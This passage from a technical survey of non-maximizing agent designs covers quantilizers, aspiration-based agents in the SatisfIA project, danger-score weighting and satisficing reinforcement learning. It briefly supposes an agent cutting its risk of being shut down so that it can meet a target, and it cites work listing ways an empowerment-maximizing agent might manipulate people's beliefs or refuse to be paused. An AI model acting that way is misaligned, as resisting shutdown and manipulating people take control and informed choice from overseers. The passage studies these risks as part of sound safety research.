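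How much quality a limit sacrifices also depends on how quickly the benefits of searching diminish. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives a formula for normally distributed answer quality. Even with a perfect reward model, the expected quality of the best of N answers is at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. The best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above average and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. A moderate limit therefore sacrifices little quality in this case, since drawing 100 times as many samples adds only 1.4 standard deviations while making the cap on hidden harm 100 times looser.

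Quantilizing sacrifices far more performance when success depends on an idea that people almost never have. If a mathematician would find a certain proof one time in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds it at most one time in ten million. The same limit applies to brilliant and catastrophic actions because it depends only on how rare they are.

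## Agents that aim at a set level instead of a maximum

A quantilizer still ranks plans by a score where higher is better, and relies on random choice to avoid extreme ones. The SatisfIA project, led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, does without such a score. It designs agents whose users specify a quantity and the level or range they want for it. For many quantities, such as a patient's weight or the planet's temperature, a target level or range is more suitable than "as much as possible". One of the project's examples is a climate-managing system that must keep global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering world GDP.

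An aspiration-based agent told to get 5 has to deliver 5 on average, so it fails if its average is too high as well as if it is too low. This differs from a satisficer told to get at least 5, which may deliver 5 million.

### Keeping the average on target

The agent needs a world model, which predicts how likely each result of each action is in every situation (state). By working backwards from the end of the task, the agent finds the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach after each action. It then repeats four steps:

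1. Give each action its own aspiration. If the current aspiration lies within the action's range, keep it. Otherwise move it to the nearer end of the range.
2. Pick one action whose aspiration is at or below the current one, and one whose aspiration is at or above it.
3. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current aspiration.
4. Take the action, observe the new state and set an aspiration for the rest of the task.

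Suppose the aspiration is 5 and the two actions have expected totals of 2 and 10. If p is the probability of the higher action, then 10p + 2(1 − p) = 5, so

p = (5 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.375.

Suppose a household robot should bring home 5 apples on average. The market is open with probability 0.8 and sells up to 10 apples, so the robot can achieve any expected total from 0 to 8 by going there. Its target of 5 is 62.5% of the way up that range, and it keeps this relative position when it arrives. If the market is open, the new range is 0 to 10 and the new aspiration is 6.25. If the market is closed, the aspiration is 0. The average is therefore 0.8 × 6.25 = 5. A robot that still aimed for 5 at the open market would bring home only 4 on average.

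In general, let an action have the range from L to H and the aspiration e, and let λ = (e − L)/(H − L). If the agent then receives an amount r and reaches a state with the range from L′ to H′, its new aspiration is

L′ + λ(H′ − L′).

L is the average of r + L′ over the possible next states, and H is the average of r + H′. The amount received plus the new aspiration therefore averages L + λ(H − L), which is e. Applying this argument at every step proves that the expected total equals the original aspiration. The proof requires an accurate world model, an attainable aspiration, and a task that ends without returning to an earlier state.

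An agent that aims to make a million paperclips on average avoids one part of the argument that a limited goal gives an agent unlimited reasons to seek certainty. If there is a 20% chance that people will shut it down before it has made any, it can aim for 1.25 million in the other cases and still average a million. But if its factory can make only 1.2 million, it can reach that average only by lowering the risk of shutdown. An agent whose aspiration is the highest average it can achieve has to maximise, so the design restrains an agent only when its task is modest compared with what it could achieve.

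### Several quantities, and the chances of events

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to tasks with several quantities. The user specifies a set of acceptable combinations of averages, such as ten oranges or apples in total for at most €1 each. The set must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable.

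With one quantity, the agent steers between a policy (a complete rule for acting) that gives the lowest total and one that gives the highest. Two quantities require three reference policies, whose results form a triangle around the desired point. Suppose a user wants to buy an average of 5 apples for an average of €4, and the reference policies are to buy nothing, buy 10 apples for €10, and buy 10 apples for €4. Following them with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 gives the desired averages. In general, d quantities require d + 1 reference policies.

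The agent doesn't have to follow these policies. At each step it picks one candidate action freely and one counterweight action for each reference policy. For each candidate, it shifts a copy of the acceptable set, shrinking it if necessary, until the copy fits within what that candidate can achieve. It then finds the mixture of candidates that makes the freely chosen action as likely as possible while staying within the original set.

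Once the agent has its reference policies, the computation at each step grows linearly with the number of actions and does not depend on the number of states. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long it takes to find the reference policies, but in simulations the number of attempts grew roughly linearly with the number of quantities. Before starting, the agent must also go through every possible transition between states, which is feasible in a small test problem but not in a detailed model of an economy.

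The same framework covers goals about events. If a quantity is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability of the event, as with a step-shaped utility function. A user who wants a parcel to arrive with probability at least 0.9 sets the range from 0.9 to 1. A second quantity can be 1 if damage occurs and 0 otherwise, with a range from 0 to 0.01. This limit on damage resembles Telser's cap on the chance of failure, except that the agent doesn't then maximise a mean.

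The agent also resembles the resolute investor who keeps to a plan after the coin has landed. When the robot finds the market open, it buys more than 5 apples because the market might have been closed, even though that possibility has passed. Two robots in the same market can therefore act differently if they arrived with different aspirations.

### What the leftover freedom is for

Usually only one policy, or a few, achieves a maximum, whereas a great many can achieve an average of 5. The agent can therefore choose among them on other grounds. Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria, including these:

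- How widely the total varies around its average.
- How far the agent's behaviour departs from a default policy, which it might learn by observing people.
- The "disordering potential" of a state, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from there if it tried.

The default policy has the same role as a quantilizer's base distribution and is just as hard to obtain. Disordering potential requires no examples of human behaviour. If the agent can only choose between two certain outcomes in a state, the potential is 1 bit, and with a thousand such outcomes it is about 10 bits. An agent that prefers low disordering potential avoids states from which a malfunction could have many different effects.

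Disordering potential counts possibilities without regard to how bad they are, so a room with a thousand harmless switches scores worse than a room with a single switch that launches a missile. This example casts doubt on SatisfIA's assumption that useful safety criteria can be largely independent of human values, at least when disordering potential is used on its own.

### When the average is right and every outcome is wrong

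This freedom also allows terrible policies. If totals can range from 0 to 10, an agent can meet an aspiration of 5 exactly, on average, by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to minimise or maximise the total. A climate-managing system could likewise choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that give the right average temperature. Replacing the aspiration of 5 with a range from 4 to 6 doesn't help, because the range applies to the average and not to each outcome.

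Users can exclude the gamble by treating an extreme outcome as an event and capping its probability at, say, 0.001, but they have to anticipate each dangerous event. The other safeguards are the criteria, and simple criteria can perform badly.

In *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, Heitzig (2024) tried two such designs on a small problem. An agent has seven days to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. Collecting two a day would avoid extremes altogether.

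| What the agent tries to do each day | Apples harvested on days 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Keep its aspiration near the middle of what would still be possible | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Keep the day's harvest close to zero | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |

Both criteria were meant to prevent extreme actions, but both led to the largest possible harvest on two days. When the two were added together, the agent still harvested six on the first day. Heitzig attributes the failures mainly to looking only one step ahead. Measures such as disordering potential take later steps into account, but they require the agent to predict much more.

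Even with better criteria, an agent that always takes the action with the best safety score is maximising again, with the safety score as its proxy. Dima and colleagues therefore recommend using the criteria only to make some actions more likely than others. The agent picks action a with a probability proportional to exp(−βg(a)), where g(a) is the action's danger score and β sets how strongly the score affects the choice.

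Suppose ten actions are acceptable and one of them is catastrophic. The table shows how often the agent picks the catastrophic one when the nine harmless actions each have a danger score of 1.

| β | Score detects the danger (3) | Score misses the danger (0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.0005% | 94% |

Designers should set β high if they trust the score and low otherwise. A quantilizer's designers face much the same choice when they set q, but this rule lacks the quantilizer's limit on harmful actions unless the designers also restrict the scores and β. The aspiration guarantees only the average total, so the agent's safety depends on the criteria.

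Heitzig's later work relies more openly on an objective. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose agents that explicitly try to increase people's power, their ability to pursue a wide variety of goals. The maximisation is "soft", but more human power still counts as better. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) lists undesirable behaviour that can result from this objective, including manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to be paused. An agent has a reason to refuse a pause if it can do more for people while it is running.

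### Learning to hit a target

All of this assumes the agent already has a good world model. The project began with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. An intern supervised by Heitzig spent two months adapting Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the expected total for each action in each state. The adapted agent mixes actions to reach a target instead of taking the action with the highest estimate, as a maximiser would.

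The first version always aimed for a fixed position λ between the lowest and highest estimates, where 0 meant minimising and 1 meant maximising. This kept the agent from maximising, but λ alone was not enough to predict its results. Suppose the agent must make one choice to reach a prize stage worth up to 20. It gets there with probability λ and then earns 20λ on average, so its expected total is 20λ². With λ at one half, that is 5 instead of 10. In experiments, the relationship between λ and the agent's results was linear in bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines, but curved in a simulated boat race.

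The second version passed an aspiration from state to state, as the planning agent does. It worked best in the bandit problems and fell short in more complex tasks, because it needs much more accurate estimates than a maximiser. Suppose two actions are worth 4 and 20, but the agent estimates 2 and 10. A maximiser still picks the better action, but an agent with a target of 5 picks it with probability 0.375 and gets 10 on average, twice its target. Early in training the estimates were often far too low, so the agent took the highest-valued actions available, as a maximiser would.

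Subtracting each reward from the target was more stable, although it has no guarantee. In a later version, two separately trained agents supplied the lower and upper limits. After 100,000 steps in the bandit and boat-racing tasks, both agents had settled on their final behaviour but still underestimated its value. Passing on a rescaled aspiration matched subtraction only after a million training steps, and this version still did poorly at navigating an empty grid.

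SatisfIA reports that planning with a ready-made world model worked much better. This avoids the difficulty of learning the values, though Dima and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which learning seemed viable for a single quantity. They also point to decision transformers, neural networks that choose actions to produce a requested total. These are closer to how developers build current AI systems, but training does not guarantee that the network will reach the requested total.

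The project's other requirements make its method hard to apply to language models. The designers must write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from the world model, so that training cannot produce a hidden maximiser. This rules out a single large network that both predicts the world and decides what to do.

### Targets that guide exploration

Other researchers use a target to decide when an agent should stop experimenting. Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, gave a neural-network agent a target for its total reward, G, and calculated an aspiration level for each state:

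aspiration level = βG + (1 − β) × (highest estimated value of any action).

Here β is the agent's recent shortfall as a share of G, or 0 if there is none. In one task, the agent earned 1 for each step it balanced a pole, up to 200 steps, and G was 195. If its recent average is 150, β is 45/195, or 0.23. If the best action has an estimated value of 160, the aspiration level is 168, which no action reaches, so the agent keeps exploring. Once its average reaches 195, β is 0 and the agent favours the action with the highest estimated value, so it has no reason to hold its total at 195 if it can get 200.

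The target helped the agent learn. Over 100 simulations, the agent with the target balanced the pole better than both a standard learning agent and one given a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. In a second task, the agents had to find a reward at one of 49 end points. When the reward was hard to reach, the agent with the target was averaging 0.8 out of 1 by the 100,000th attempt, while the agent with the bonus took about 200,000 attempts to reach a similar average. These were small tasks in which the researchers knew what a good total was.

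Setting the target too high can undo the benefit. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, studied a simpler rule for slot machines that pay 1 or 0. It scores each machine by

(share of plays so far) × (average payout − aspiration level),

and plays the machine with the highest score. Suppose machine A pays out 80% of the time and has had 90 plays, while machine B pays out 60% of the time and has had 10.

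| Aspiration level | Score of A | Score of B | Next play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 × (−0.1) = −0.01 | A |
| 1.0 | 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.18 | 0.1 × (−0.4) = −0.04 | B |

With a level of 0.7, machine A is good enough and the agent keeps playing it. With a level of 1, both machines fall short, but B's total shortfall is smaller because the agent has played it less. However much the agent learns, in the long run it plays B a third of the time, because the scores balance when it has played A twice as often as B.

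Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight machines, measuring loss as the shortfall from always playing the best machine. With the level halfway between the best and second-best machines, their rule lost less than a rival satisficing method. With an unattainable level of 1, the rule's losses kept growing at a steady rate. Letting the agent lower the level as evidence came in brought its losses below those of the rival method. In the example with two machines, the adjusted level would be about 0.91 after 10 plays of B and 0.80 after 50.

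The halfway level gives such good results because only the best machine meets it, so the satisficer chooses as a maximiser would. The researchers had to know the machines' true payout rates to set this level. When the agent adjusts the level itself, it moves the level towards the best average it has seen, much as Gilboa and Schmeidler's "realistic" player does.

Other recent designs raise the target as the agent improves. Nakamura, Takahashi and Kono (2025), in *Dual Reinforcement Learning for Satisficing Levels in Target-Oriented Exploration*, divide learning into reaching a goal and then adjusting it step by step. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) applies a similar idea, from the economist Reinhard Selten, to several goals at once. If some option meets every current level, the agent raises the level of its most urgent goal when a higher one is within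 reach, and otherwise leaves the levels unchanged. If no option meets all the levels, it lowers them, but never below a survival floor. This rule keeps the agent from demanding too much but sets no upper limit on what it will eventually seek.
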